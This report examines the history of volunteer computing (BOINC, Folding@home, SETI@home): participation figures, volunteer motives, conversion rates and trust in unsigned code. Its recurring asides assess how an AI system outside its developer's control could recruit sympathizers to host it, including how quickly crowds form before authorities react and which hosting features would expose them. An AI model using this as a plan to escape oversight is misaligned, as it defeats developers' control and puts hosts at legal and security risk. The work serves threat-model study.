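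When a server does not respond, the BOINC client keeps trying at increasing intervals, so a computer resumes work once the service is back, without its owner having to do anything or even know about the outage. An AI system would therefore probably lose fewer hosts to a temporary interruption than to a change that required them to install something, as SETI@home's move to BOINC did.

In May 2026, World Community Grid's *By project* page listed four research projects as active, three of which had begun while IBM ran the grid. In August 2026, all of BOINC had only about 2,000 more active users than World Community Grid alone had in January 2023.

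## Folding@home and the surge of 2020

Folding@home came close to joining BOINC. In 2004 Anderson and the project's founder, Vijay Pande of Stanford University, began testing the Folding@home client as a BOINC job. They dropped the arrangement in 2006 because it brought Folding@home no real benefit. Pande later told Anderson that his technical staff found BOINC far too complicated. Folding@home therefore kept its own volunteers and its own statistics, which count participants differently from BOINC's.

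Pande's group launched the project in October 2000 to simulate how proteins fold into their working shapes. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), one processor needed about a day to simulate a nanosecond of a protein's motion, so a few microseconds would have taken decades. The group released its software to the public as a screen saver. In about 12 months, more than 40,000 active participants supplied 10,000 years of processor time, an average of three months each. SETI@home, after a year of heavy press coverage, had at least ten times as many active users.

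### The PlayStation 3

In March 2007 Sony released a Folding@home client for its PlayStation 3 games console. Owners had to start it to take part, and they could not play games while it ran. From September 2008 it was part of Life with PlayStation, an application that also offered other services. A press release carried by GamesIndustry.biz, *One Million PlayStation 3 Users Participate in Folding@home Research Project*, claimed that roughly 10,000 consoles could do as much work as 100,000 PCs.

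The release also announced that a million console users had registered. MCV's *Folding@home hits one million* put the rate at 3,000 new users a day. At that rate, reaching the first million would have taken about eleven months, until early 2008. bit-tech's *PS3 Folding@Home hits a million users* reported that consoles were supplying 74% of the project's total computing power, which had recently passed one petaFLOPS.

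When Sony ended the programme, PlayStation Blog's *PS3 system software update v4.30* (2012) reported totals of more than 15 million users and more than 100 million hours of computing. Both totals are hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Growing from one million users to 15 million in under five years would have required about 8,000 new users a day, nearly three times the earlier rate. Sony may have counted everyone who opened Life with PlayStation for any reason.

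The hours average fewer than seven per user, equivalent to about 2,000 consoles running continuously throughout the programme. That many consoles could not have supplied 74% of a petaFLOPS, because each would have had to run faster than its main processor allowed. Either most of the hours fell in the early years or Sony's total is too low. But even if the true total was ten times higher, the average user gave less than three days of computing, so most of the 15 million can only have tried the program briefly.

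Sony announced the closure on 22 October 2012, and Folding@home retired the client on 6 November. *Farewell to Folding* (2012), a fan magazine article, mourned the end of a team of console owners, some of whom had only a day's notice. Its writer blamed Sony's financial losses, while Sony said the decision came out of discussions with Stanford. According to Engadget's *Folding@Home packs up on PlayStation 3* (2012), consoles were still the second-largest contributors after Windows machines. Graphics processors in PCs already did most of the project's computing, so the project probably lost only modest capacity.

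Sony's decision removed every console from Folding@home, even if its owner wanted to continue. An AI system that depended on consoles or phones could be cut off in the same way by the companies that control their software. Owners of ordinary PCs have more control over what they run.

### From 30,000 devices to a million

At the start of 2020, about 30,000 devices were running Folding@home, which Greg Bowman now led from Washington University in St. Louis. Around the end of February, the project announced that it would study the new coronavirus. Over 400,000 new devices joined within two weeks, according to Folding@home's *2020 in review, and happy new year 2021!* That is about 29,000 a day, almost the rate of sign-ups for SETI@home in its first week. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021), the project's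 own paper on the results, reports over a million devices in less than three months.

Other counts from that spring range from under 400,000 to over four million, mainly because they are counts of different things. A computer has a central processor (CPU) with several cores, each of which can run its own calculation, and often a graphics processor (GPU) as well. The project's statistics page listed CPUs, cores and GPUs separately, and treated a CPU or GPU as active if it had returned work within the last 50 days. Shilov (2020) reproduced the page's figures for 25 March in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*: 593,983 CPUs with 4.63 million cores, and 435,563 GPUs.

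The CPUs and GPUs add up to 1.03 million. Merritt probably used this sum when he wrote in *Virus War Goes Viral* that more than a million computers had joined the network. However, a PC that ran jobs on both its CPU and its GPU is counted twice. If nearly all the GPUs were in such PCs, there were about 600,000 computers, and Merritt also mentions "as many as 700,000 home PCs".

The highest figure comes from an article for the university dated 25 June, *Folding@home's fight against COVID-19 enlists big tech, gamers, pro soccer*, in which Strait (2020) wrote that over four million computers were helping. She was almost certainly given the number of cores, because the project's paper reports a peak of 4.8 million cores, and four million computers would have had little more than one core each.

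| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2001 | Over 40,000 | Active participants | *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* |
| Early 2008 | 1 million | Registered console users | GamesIndustry.biz |
| October 2012 | Over 15 million | Console users since 2007 | PlayStation Blog |
| January 2020 | About 30,000 | Active devices | Folding@home |
| 25 March 2020 | 593,983 | CPUs active within 50 days | Shilov |
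| 25 March 2020 | 435,563 | GPUs active within 50 days | Shilov |
| Peak, spring 2020 | About 280,000 | GPUs active within 3 days | Zimmerman and colleagues |
| Peak, spring 2020 | 4.8 million | CPU cores active within 3 days | Zimmerman and colleagues |
| June 2020 | Over 4 million | "Computers", probably CPU cores | Strait |

The 50-day rule works well enough for a stable project, but it overstates participation during a surge. Someone who ran the client for a single evening on 10 March still counted as active on 25 April. The late-March figures therefore include nearly everyone who had tried the program since the announcement, even those who had already given up. The project's paper uses a much stricter three-day window. At the peak, about 280,000 GPUs met that test, when the 50-day count was probably well above 435,563. At least a third of the "active" GPUs had thus returned nothing for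 three days, though some may have been waiting for work or still busy with a long job.

The number of volunteers is harder to estimate, partly because the project protects their anonymity. On 25 March the average CPU had 7.8 cores. At that ratio, 4.8 million cores would belong to about 615,000 computers. If volunteers averaged between one computer and the 1.6 typical of SETI@home, there were roughly 385,000 to 615,000 volunteers at the peak. Zimmerman and colleagues write of more than a million citizen scientists, but they may have counted devices as people or included everyone who had ever joined.

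The starting figure of 30,000 devices is also somewhat uncertain. In *F@H OS Stats*, a thread on the project's forum, a volunteer compared an old copy of the statistics page with one from about 20 March and found that the number of CPUs had risen from 110,685 to 386,529. The old copy seems to date from before the surge, because it shows 99 petaFLOPS, a level the project was already approaching in 2016. The 30,000 may include only devices that had returned work within a few days, or only GPUs, since 99 petaFLOPS corresponds to about 27,000 GPUs at the speed the project assumes for each. By 25 March, the number of CPUs had grown about fivefold from the count in the old copy, while the project's figures imply that the number of devices had grown more than thirtyfold. The actual growth in the number of computers was probably between the two.

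### An exaFLOPS, and too few jobs

On 25 March the project announced that it had passed one exaFLOPS, a billion billion operations per second. The page that Shilov copied shows 1.55 exaFLOPS, which counts the GPUs' work as the number of operations an ordinary PC processor would need to get the same result. Such a processor may need several operations where a GPU needs one. Without this conversion, the total was 0.77 exaFLOPS.

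Zimmerman and colleagues also used the converted measure, but with the three-day window and deliberately low assumptions about each device. They estimated a peak of 1.01 exaFLOPS, about five times the theoretical maximum of Summit, then the world's fastest conventional supercomputer. The total on the statistics page later passed 2.4 exaFLOPS. GPUs did nearly all of this work. Macs ran jobs only on their CPUs, so the page's figures for them give the output of a typical core. At that rate, all 4.63 million cores together supplied about 3% of the total on 25 March.

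The servers could not keep up with the new volunteers. Many Folding@home jobs continue a simulation from where another volunteer's computer left off, so the servers have to receive each result before they can send out the next piece. Bowman told supporters on Twitter that the researchers had briefly scrambled for more servers to keep all the PCs supplied with work. The statistics page also kept failing, and a forum regular asked volunteers to tell their friends to check their points less often.

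Folding@home thanks Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Cisco, Oracle and several others for helping to expand its servers. These companies could help openly because the work was lawful and popular. An AI system that suddenly gained many sympathizers would face the same server bottleneck but would be unlikely to get the same help. In the first weeks at least, volunteers could offer far more machines than it could use.

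### What brought people in

The pandemic threatened everyone, and Zimmerman and colleagues think many people joined because the project gave them a way to act when they felt helpless. Merritt quotes a volunteer who said contributing had improved their state of mind. People were also stuck at home near their computers, and some had time to follow the project's progress online. They could install the client in a few minutes and help without leaving the house.

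Companies and clubs publicized Folding@home. Strait lists Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker AMD among the supporters. With its matches halted by the pandemic, the Spanish football league, La Liga, lent a supercomputer it normally used to find illegal broadcasts. The technology site AnandTech ran a team that competed with one from its sister site, Tom's Hardware. Many people who had volunteered over the previous two decades also returned or increased their contribution.

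Organizations, rather than individual volunteers, ran some of the new hosts. Washington University installed the software on campus desktops that staff had left behind when they began working from home. The chip maker Nvidia released a version for company servers and computing centres. Linux is the usual system for servers, and on 25 March computers running it accounted for 13% of the CPUs and 18% of the cores. Organizations probably owned only part of that share, because many enthusiasts also run Linux at home. An estimate of the number of willing individuals should still allow for some machines owned by organizations.

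Publicity would be the easiest part of the surge to repeat for another cause. People who already sympathized with an AI system might feel the same urge to act when it made the news. The surge shows that such a crowd can form within two weeks, which leaves the authorities little time to respond beforehand.

Other conditions behind the surge would probably be missing for an AI system. Almost everyone wanted the virus defeated, whereas an AI system outside its developer's control would divide opinion, and many people would see it as the threat. Universities and large companies would be far more likely to warn against hosting it than to install it on their own machines. It would also lack Folding@home's 20 years of former volunteers and record of published research. The surge is therefore better evidence of how fast willing people can act than of how many would be willing to host an AI system.

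### After the peak

Folding@home's review of 2020 gives the number of devices in January and at the peak, but not in December. The later decline is clearest in the computing power on the statistics page, which had fallen to 24.8 petaFLOPS (12.9 without the conversion) by 31 October 2025, about 1% of the highest total in 2020.

Faster hardware should not distort this comparison, because the page's method assigns a fixed speed to every device. Zimmerman and colleagues give the assumed speeds in teraFLOPS, or thousandths of a petaFLOPS: 0.0127 for each core, and for each GPU 1.672 before conversion and 3.53 after it. With *G* GPUs and *C* cores, the two totals are

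unconverted total = 1.672*G* + 0.0127*C*

converted total = 3.53*G* + 0.0127*C*

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the cores and gives the number of GPUs, and either equation then gives the number of cores. For the totals of 25 March 2020, this method gives 423,000 GPUs and 4.7 million cores, both within 3% of the numbers on the page. For October 2025 it gives about 6,400 GPUs and 170,000 cores, which are 1.5% and just under 4% of their levels on 25 March 2020. If the page has since switched to a window shorter than 50 days, part of the fall comes from that change.

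The shares of computing power that remained after six, 12 and 24 months have to be interpolated. If computing power had fallen by a constant percentage each month from 2.4 exaFLOPS in April 2020 to the level of October 2025, 66% would have remained after six months, 44% after a year and 19% after two years. The true shares were probably lower, because people who join on impulse tend to leave early. The project produced scientific results, including more than 50 possible new drug targets on the virus's proteins, but most of the newcomers evidently still left once the emergency had passed.

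A small number of committed people now matter a great deal to Folding@home. *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026* (2026) is a volunteer team's own tally for the month. The team had only about 40 active members but ranked sixth or seventh among all teams in daily output, and one member supplied 15% of its points.

BOINC's computing power held steady, while Folding@home's fell to a quarter of its pre-pandemic level. Anderson's remark that Folding@home is holding steady while BOINC declines is therefore wrong about computing power. The remark may date from 2022 or from his revision of April 2026.

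The answer for the number of hosts depends on the disputed baseline. At 7.8 cores per CPU, the estimate for October 2025 is about 22,000 CPUs, or 28,000 devices including GPUs. That is close to the 30,000 devices of January 2020, so Anderson could be right that the project kept its usual size after the newcomers left. But it is about a fifth of the number of CPUs and GPUs implied by the volunteer's old copy of the statistics page. On that baseline, Folding@home shrank about as much as BOINC did, even though it attracted several hundred thousand new volunteers in between.

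## Who volunteers a computer, and why

Most people who lend a computer to research are men, and many work with computers for a living. In 2006 BOINC put a questionnaire on its website that anyone could answer. Saenger (2006), in *BOINC poll @ Berkeley*, shared the invitation on LHC@home's message board that July. *women crunchers*, a thread on the Einstein@Home forum, gives a count of 36,139 men and 2,449 women, evidently from this poll, so about 94% of respondents were men.

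The poll mostly reached people who read project websites and forums. Nov, Arazy and Anderson (2014), in *Scientists@Home*, instead invited 4,954 randomly selected BOINC volunteers who had been active in the previous three months. Of these, 1,843 took part and 1,202 gave usable answers. The respondents were again 94% men. Curtis (2018), in *Patterns of Participation and Motivation in Folding@home*, surveyed Folding@home volunteers and collected the results of earlier surveys of other projects.

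| Volunteers surveyed | Answers | Men | Age and work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 142,000 | 93% | 61% aged 20 to 39 | Curtis |
| BOINC poll | 38,588 | 94% | | *women crunchers* |
| World Community Grid | 15,627 | 90% | Most aged 25 to 44; 36% in IT | Curtis |
| BOINC, random sample | 1,202 | 94% | Average age 43 | Nov and colleagues |
| Docking@home, a biology project | 739 | 80% | Most of the men aged 31 to 35 | Curtis |
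| malariaControl.net, which modelled malaria | 693 | 88% | Most in IT | Curtis |
| Folding@home | 407 | 98% | 63% under 40; 37% in IT | Curtis |
| Several projects, including SETI@home | 323 | 98% | Most aged 26 to 49 | Curtis |
| Alliance Francophone, a French-speaking BOINC community | 147 | 93% | 23% in computer science | Curtis |

Strasser and colleagues reached the same result without relying on surveys, which women might be less inclined to answer. They searched 4.75 million SETI@home usernames for first names and found about a million they could use, of which 92% were probably men's. Women may be more reluctant to put their first names online, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain it.

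The evidence on occupations is weaker. Strasser and colleagues read samples of the profiles that BOINC volunteers write about themselves. Of those who mentioned a job, over 60% worked in science or IT, and another 20% had studied one of these subjects at college. However, only 2% of users had written a profile, and people with scientific jobs may be more likely to mention them on a science website.

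The average SETI@home volunteer was about 34 when they joined, nine years younger than the average active volunteer in the random BOINC sample. Either many volunteers had stayed for years and grown older, or older people were less likely to quit.

Self-selection matters most in the Folding@home survey. Curtis advertised it on the project's forum and in its newsletter, and 89% of those who answered belonged to a team. She cites an outside estimate of about 28,000 participants, so roughly 1.5% of them answered. People who had quit, or who had installed the client years ago and forgotten about it, probably never saw the survey, and people who had heard of Folding@home and decided against it had no reason to answer.

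Most of these surveys are more than ten years old. The Science Commons Initiative has run a more recent one. *BOINC Census 2024* (Contact, 2025), a post on a project's message board, announced the results, and the full anonymized data are public.

An AI system's sympathizers could be more varied, but those who managed to run its software at home would probably also be mostly technical. They would tend to own better hardware than the average household.

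### The reasons volunteers give

When projects ask volunteers why they take part, the most common answer is usually the goal of the research. In World Community Grid's member survey, almost 70% said they took part to support research in important areas of health. The next most common reason, at 58%, was to use computing power that would otherwise be wasted. Some also cared that the grid made all its results public.

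About three-quarters of respondents to the BOINC poll said they stayed in a project because its science was important and beneficial, according to *Retaining volunteers in volunteer computing projects* (Darch and Carusi, 2010). Fewer than one in six chose either of the two answers about credit, which were that the project granted it fairly and quickly or that it granted more than other projects did.

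In their own papers, the scientists and engineers who ran the projects tended instead to attribute continued participation to competition for credit. One explanation for the difference is that volunteers prefer to give the more respectable reason. Holohan and Garg, who surveyed 323 volunteers, noticed that people gave "official" reasons about helping research and "unofficial" ones about outscoring others.

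Curtis saw something similar at Folding@home. Few of her respondents said they had joined to compete. But when the project changed its points system during her study, the forums filled with angry responses. The forum regulars may not have been typical volunteers, but some volunteers clearly cared more about points than the survey answers suggest.

Curtis let people describe their reasons in their own words and then sorted the answers. A quarter wanted to contribute to science or another worthy cause, and some compared volunteering to giving money to charity. The second most common reason was to make full use of their hardware. Another 18% mentioned their own or a relative's experience of cancer, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease. These percentages are lower than World Community Grid's 70%, probably because people tick more reasons on a list than they think of unprompted.

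A sympathizer's wish to help an AI system would correspond to these volunteers' support for medical research. The personal motive might be harder to match. Someone whose mother has Alzheimer's disease has a reason to keep folding that doesn't depend on news coverage or the project's progress. A person strongly attached to an AI system might feel something comparable, but none of these surveys measured that kind of attachment.

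### Which motives predict how much people give

Nov and colleagues asked the volunteers in their BOINC sample to rate several motives from 1 to 7 and to say whether they intended to contribute more. They then calculated how strongly each motive correlated with that intention. A correlation of 0 means that the two are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

| Motive | Average rating | Correlation with intention to give more |
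|---|---|---|
| The project's goals | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| Enjoyment | 5.5 | 0.41 |
| Approval of friends, family and colleagues | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Reputation among volunteers | 3.0 | 0.39 |

Volunteers rated the project's goals highest, but those ratings had the weakest correlation with plans to give more. Almost everyone rated the goals near the top of the scale, so the ratings could do little to distinguish people who planned to give more from the rest. Support for the goals may be close to a condition for joining, while enjoyment and reputation affect what people do afterwards.

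Together, the four motives explained 31% of the variation in the volunteers' intentions. That is a respectable share for a questionnaire, but it leaves out many other factors, such as how many computers a volunteer owned. The method may also exaggerate the correlations, because people who tend to give high ratings will rate both their motives and their intentions highly, even if the two are barely related.

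In an earlier analysis, the same three researchers matched SETI@home volunteers' answers to their recent average credit, which records the work their computers had actually done. Volunteers who intended to do more earned more credit. Enjoyment had the strongest link to that intention, while support for the project's goals had no significant link.

Nov and colleagues also compared motives with activity logs in a 2010 study of 274 randomly chosen SETI@home volunteers. Those who belonged to a team contributed more. Accounts of the other results conflict. Curtis writes that enjoyment and reputation were unrelated to how much people contributed, whereas Nov and colleagues write that "personal enhancement" went with larger contributions. Their account is probably more reliable because they ran the study, but they may be using the term for something narrower.

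Joining a team probably does lead people to contribute somewhat more computing time, because team members help each other with technical problems and notice when somebody stops. The link between team membership and contribution doesn't prove this, though, since a volunteer with six computers has more reason to join a team than one with an old laptop, and teams have more reason to want that volunteer.

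All these volunteers had already joined, so the results can't show which motives separate people who join from people who don't, but they suggest that belief in the cause poorly predicts how much computing a host would supply. An AI system's sympathizers would probably believe in its cause, but the system would have trouble offering them the same standing. A public leaderboard would identify its hosts to the authorities, and the friends and relatives whose approval matters to ordinary volunteers might well object.

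### People who enjoy the hardware

Curtis spent eighteen months studying Folding@home, and many of her findings concern overclockers, hobbyists who build custom machines and push them to run as fast as possible. Folding@home lets them measure the result, because a faster machine earns more points. Some spend thousands of dollars on a machine, and many of the machines need elaborate cooling systems that use liquid nitrogen.

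She estimated from a list of all registered participants that about 10,000 overclockers had contributed at some time. She counted everyone with at least several hundred thousand points, assuming that an ordinary PC could not earn that many. She also cites an estimate that overclockers supply more than half of all volunteer computing.

She approached 50 of them and interviewed eight by email, too few to show how common their views were. Two of the eight became committed to the cause only after they had started taking part. One had at first thought Folding@home was a program that tests whether a computer can run at full load without crashing, and was amazed when he looked into it and learned that it did science. The other had started out wanting to build the best computer he could and later came to care more about fighting disease.

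This matters for any estimate that starts from a count of people who already support a cause, because such a count would have missed some of the most productive volunteers when they joined. An AI system might likewise attract hobbyists who wanted to see what their machines could do with it. They would count as sympathizers only if they knew whose workloads they were running and favoured the system, and that could change over time.

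Existing communities also brought in people with no particular interest in the research. One of Folding@home's largest and most successful teams, Brony@home, is made up of adult fans of the cartoon series *My Little Pony*. Other teams formed around computer games, science fiction films and hardware manufacturers. Members recruited each other on their own forums and often became friends. A sympathizer who belonged to a group like this might host an AI system partly out of loyalty to its other members.

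### How much the largest donors supply

Darch and Carusi drew a random sample of 1,000 active volunteers at Climateprediction.net and classed about 10% of them as "Super-Crunchers". This group had earned about 60% of the project's credit. Many ran several computers for long hours, some of them day and night, and most supported one to three projects.

Within that group, 0.2% of active volunteers had earned more than 10% of the credit. In a sample of 1,000 people, that is two volunteers. Their exact share of the credit is unreliable, since replacing either of them could have changed it a great deal, but their presence in a random sample suggests that the project had other donors on that scale.

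At SETI@home, as described earlier, the top 10% of volunteers did 71% of the work, the next 40% did 27%, and the bottom half did 2%. On average, a volunteer in the top 10% did nearly 180 times as much work as one in the bottom half.

Hardware explains some of this, but work is also concentrated in other kinds of citizen science. Strasser and colleagues found that the top 10% of contributors did 79% of the work on the image-sorting site Zooniverse and 69% on the wildlife site iNaturalist. Some people put far more into a voluntary activity than others, however many computers they own.

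The largest donors don't necessarily have the most influence on other volunteers. Curtis found that the people who kept the forums running and answered newcomers' questions came from a small, committed core, which included some of the overclockers and about 30 people who tested new software. Darch and Carusi describe a similar group of testers at Climateprediction.net, many of whom took part in a dozen or more projects. A volunteer who splits a computer's time among that many projects earns little credit in any of them, so leader boards understate what these people do.

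### From hearing about a project to joining it

A study can measure the conversion rate, the share of people told about a project who go on to run it, only if it includes people who have not yet joined. David Toth, a computer scientist at Merrimack College in Massachusetts, and his colleagues tried to measure this rate among students. They described BOINC in three different ways and asked the students whether they would run it. About 5% said they definitely would, and another 10 to 15% said they might.

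Toth, Nichols and Mayer report in *Increasing Participation in Volunteer Computing* that the choice of description made no difference to how likely people were to take part. This suggests that willingness depends more on people's existing views or circumstances than on the wording of the appeal, though the result is less conclusive because so few people say yes. If 100 students had read each description, for example, a difference between five acceptances in one group and ten in another could easily have been due to chance.

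Anderson writes that between 5% and 10% of the people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and he cites Toth's study in support. The lower figure matches the share of students who said they would "definitely" take part. The upper figure would also require between a third and a half of those who said they "might" to join. But Toth asked people what they would do, so the study doesn't directly support a claim about how many actually take part.

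People usually say they will do more than they actually do, and several features of this study would widen that gap. A student could say yes without installing anything or paying for electricity. Some may have wanted to please the researchers. Others may have meant it and then forgotten, or changed their minds when they saw the settings or began to worry about malware.

Even among people who sign up, many never contribute. Foldit is an online game in which players solve puzzles about the shapes of proteins. Strasser and colleagues found that 533,322 people had opened an account, but only 119,183 of them, or 22%, had ever completed a puzzle. On the LHC@home team mentioned earlier, 418 of 555 members, or 75%, had ever earned credit. Playing Foldit takes much more effort than running BOINC, which probably explains most of the difference.

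If the students who said "definitely" had followed through at these rates, between 1.1% and 3.8% of all the students would have run BOINC. Some who said "might" would also have joined, but some who said "definitely" would never have opened an account, since that takes more effort than answering a question. A reasonable working estimate of the conversion rate is 1 to 4%, with 5% as a generous upper limit.

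Nobody knows how many people heard about these projects, so their histories can't show whether Anderson's rates are right. SETI@home had about two million accounts after a year. At Anderson's rates, 20 to 40 million people would have learned of it, which is possible. Folding@home had an estimated 385,000 to 615,000 volunteers at its peak in 2020. At the same rates, only 4 to 12 million people would have learned of it, which seems too few for a project with support from Microsoft, Amazon and the Spanish football league. So probably fewer than 5% of the people who learned of Folding@home volunteered, unless "learning about" a project means more than seeing it mentioned.

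Anderson used his figure to estimate how large volunteer computing could become. He counted more than two billion desktop and laptop computers in the world, so a participation rate of 5 to 10% would mean 100 to 200 million computers. About 700,000 devices were actually taking part, less than 0.04% of the two billion. Most owners had presumably never heard of volunteer computing, and many who had joined had already left, but with a gap this wide, scaling a survey result up to the whole world looks risky.

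The main difficulty in applying Toth's 5% to an AI system is choosing the right group to multiply it by. His students had not been selected for their interest in volunteer computing, so the figure already reflects that most of them didn't care much about it. Taking 5% of the people who sympathize with an AI system would therefore allow for indifference twice. The rate among sympathizers could be much higher. It could also be lower, because Toth asked about lawful research, while hosting an AI system outside its developer's control could bring legal trouble.

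### What payment added

Most of the Folding@home volunteers whom Curtis surveyed wanted no further reward. A quarter did, and suggested badges, laboratory tours, discounts, cash or small prizes. The most popular idea, suggested by 31 of the 407, was a tax deduction for the electricity. About 20 wanted scientific papers to acknowledge volunteers more.

Payment could even discourage some people. Nov and colleagues discuss a well-known effect in which a reward makes a task less enjoyable because it feels like an attempt to control the person doing it. A reward can also make a task more enjoyable if people see it as a sign of trust. They found that volunteers who cared more about reputation also tended to enjoy taking part more, but they did not test payment.

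Two schemes have offered to pay BOINC volunteers. Charity Engine pooled the small value of each computer's work into lottery prizes. Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency launched in 2013, gives volunteers new coins according to how much work their computers have recently done. This mainly benefits people who already contribute a lot. If SETI@home had paid its volunteers this way, the top 10% would have received most of the coins, and an owner with one ordinary PC would have had little financial reason to join.

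The number of active BOINC users kept falling despite both schemes, though the fall might have been steeper without them. BOINC's statistics could miss some people who joined for the lottery, because a company that connects its members' machines through one account would count as one user with thousands of hosts. Payment may have added more computers than the user counts indicate, but those counts are no evidence that it brought in a large new group of people.

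## Why volunteers trusted code they had not seen

A volunteer who installs the BOINC client also agrees to run new programs that the chosen project can send later without asking again. The server can also have the client download, upload or delete files that don't belong to a particular job. BOINC's own code is public, but projects don't have to publish their scientific programs, so even volunteers with the time and skill to read the code could not always do so.

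### What the safeguards protect against

A hacker who broke into a project's server could in principle send malware to every computer attached to it. To prevent this, BOINC requires projects to sign their programs. Staff calculate a short fingerprint of the program's files, encrypt it with a secret key and send the result along with the files. The client can check this signature but cannot produce one. Anderson recommends keeping the key on a physically secure computer that never connects to a network, so that a hacker who controls the server still can't sign anything. Staff then have to carry each new program to that computer, for example on a USB drive.

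The signature only proves that a program came from whoever holds the key. It doesn't protect volunteers from dishonest project staff or a serious bug in the program.

Projects do not sign the input files for each job, because signing is a manual step and a single server can hand out hundreds of jobs per second. The client compares each input file with a fingerprint from the server, which catches accidental damage, but a hacker who controlled the server could presumably change both the file and the fingerprint. This usually matters little because the input is only data for a signed program to process. However, some projects send an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs, as an input file. Anderson acknowledges that hackers could substitute a different one, but he considers the danger small because a program inside a virtual machine can't reach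 any of the host's files except its own input and output.

Virtual machines are also the strongest protection against a faulty or malicious program, and Anderson considers them safe enough to run untrusted code. They help only if the project has packaged its programs to run in them and the volunteer has installed the virtual machine software, which BOINC's recommended Windows installer includes.

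BOINC can run ordinary programs under a separate, low-privilege account that can't read or change the owner's files. Anderson writes that the Windows and Mac installers create this account. An article on IBM's blog, however, says the protection is the default on every system except Windows, where the owner has to take extra steps to turn it on. Both descriptions could be right if the Windows installer offers the account as an option. In 2018, 85% of the desktops and laptops in volunteer computing ran Windows, so if IBM's description is correct, most volunteers probably ran project programs with access to the volunteers' files.

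The list of vetted projects protects people from joining a fraudulent project by mistake. The client fetches the current list from a server that the BOINC team runs. But the list is only advisory, because anyone can set up a BOINC server, and the client will run jobs from a project the team has never heard of.

Volunteers who don't want to run a project's own program can compile one from the source code, if the project has published it. The project typically supplies sample jobs with known results so that they can check their version. Many people who did this at SETI@home wanted a faster program, and other volunteers could install their versions instead of the official one. Anyone who did so was trusting a fellow volunteer, rather than the project, to supply the program.

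Most of these measures protect the owner's files but do much less to control what a job does over the internet. BOINC has a category for jobs such as web crawling, which use the connection more than the processor. Volunteers had little reason to worry that a university would use their connection for something illegal. People hosting an AI system would have more reason to worry, and a virtual machine that kept their files safe would not rule out such use.

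### Technical safeguards or familiar names

Most early volunteers don't seem to have depended on these safeguards. About a million people were taking part in SETI@home around 2000, before Anderson had written any of BOINC, and researchers first proposed virtual machines for BOINC in 2007. Half of the volunteers left when SETI@home moved to BOINC, which had better protection, so security was evidently not what they most wanted from the software. However, people may have been less wary of unfamiliar programs in 1999, and the safeguards may have helped later by preventing a disaster that would have driven volunteers away.

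Volunteers also had few independent assessments to go on. Abawajy (2008) noted in *Security and privacy threats to volunteer computing* that many researchers had written about the benefits of volunteer computing but few had yet written about its dangers. One serious review took place when IBM was considering moving World Community Grid to BOINC. IBM's security experts found several vulnerabilities that Anderson hadn't known about, and he fixed them, but earlier volunteers had already trusted the software with those flaws in it.

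The reputation of the organization in charge seems to have mattered more. In *Public grid computing participation*, Taylor (2007) found that it significantly predicted whether PC owners took part, as did how necessary the project seemed and how much other volunteering the owner did. The World Community Grid Wiki, a fan site, has a page for new members who worry about security. It first addresses whether IBM really runs the project, pointing to an IBM press release and a video featuring an IBM executive and a United Nations Development Programme official. The writer evidently expected the two organizations' names to reassure newcomers more than an explanation of signing keys would.

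Enthusiasts depended less on famous names. In *A Climate of Trust* (2008), Darch, Carusi and Jirotka found that some of the testers at Climateprediction.net took part in more than 30 BOINC projects, many of them still in testing. Few of those projects can have had a public reputation. The status pages described earlier show fewer recently active users at LHC@home than at the little-known NumberFields@home. The pages may have different dates, but CERN's name clearly wasn't attracting large numbers of volunteers. After running BOINC for years without trouble, enthusiasts may have trusted the platform and other volunteers enough to try a project they knew little about.

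Some volunteers did look closely at the technical protection. In *Reasons some people avoid BOINC projects*, a thread on Rosetta@home's forum, Feet1st (2006) put security first in a list of reasons people gave for staying away. The first worry was that the program might search the hard drive for private information. Feet1st had read a guide to running BOINC safely and found it hardly reassuring because so much of it was about risks. Another volunteer replied that security had been his biggest concern too. He had set up his computer so that a hostile program couldn't read his private files even if all of BOINC's own protection failed, and after that he felt comfortable running BOINC around the clock.

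Organizations were harder to convince. The same volunteer passed on a message from an employee who had asked the head of a company with a couple of hundred desktops to join World Community Grid. The reply mentioned possible vulnerabilities. Eight years later, in the World Community Grid thread *Eliminate one reason why members stop contributing* (2014), one member wrote that the grid was the only BOINC project to encrypt its connections, and that it did so to satisfy companies that lent their machines. Another still thought people's security concerns needed a better answer.

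These are the views of people who already used the forums. People who never joined are harder to study, although their distrust would have mattered most. A text reproduced in an AnandTech forum thread, *Promotion of boinc to friends?*, acknowledges that nontechnical people often have "well-founded" concerns about security. It also lists the difficulty of installing the software, so it can't show how many people stayed away because of security alone.

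*Towards Human-Centred Crowd Computing* (Fernando, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 219 people about lending their phones' processing power. The survey assumed no experience of volunteer computing and described two imaginary apps, one from a national statistics office and one from the local police, who needed help searching photos for a missing child. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), participants rated their likelihood of installing the police app at an average of 5.8 if they knew the child's family and 5.0 if the child was a stranger. Their comments raised worries about the battery, their data allowance and interference with other apps. Some wanted to be able to lend their phones only to people on a trusted list.

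The survey therefore suggests that many people will consider lending a device for a good cause, at least when they only have to tick a box on a form to install the app. Both apps came from public bodies, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would respond to an unknown operator.

Darch and colleagues discuss a proposal closer to that case. Some engineers wanted volunteers' computers to exchange data directly to reduce the load on the central server. Their simulations assumed that as many people would take part as before. Darch and colleagues doubted this because each volunteer would have to accept connections from strangers, and better protective software might not be enough to win people's trust. A more promising option was to allow connections only to computers that the project itself had endorsed. They did not test this argument, but it suggests that volunteers trusted a system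 partly because a known institution was at its centre.

### Machines that belonged to someone else

Some of the most serious trouble arose over who had given permission. Harrison (2001) reports that David McOwen, a computer technician at DeKalb Technical Institute, a state college in Georgia, learned in 1998 about distributed.net, a nonprofit that used spare computing power to test an encryption method. He installed its client on some of the college's computers. The college suspended him in January 2000, and he later resigned. *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case* (Bonisteel, 2002) reports that McOwen learned only in the spring of 2001 that the state was investigating him. That autumn the state charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass.

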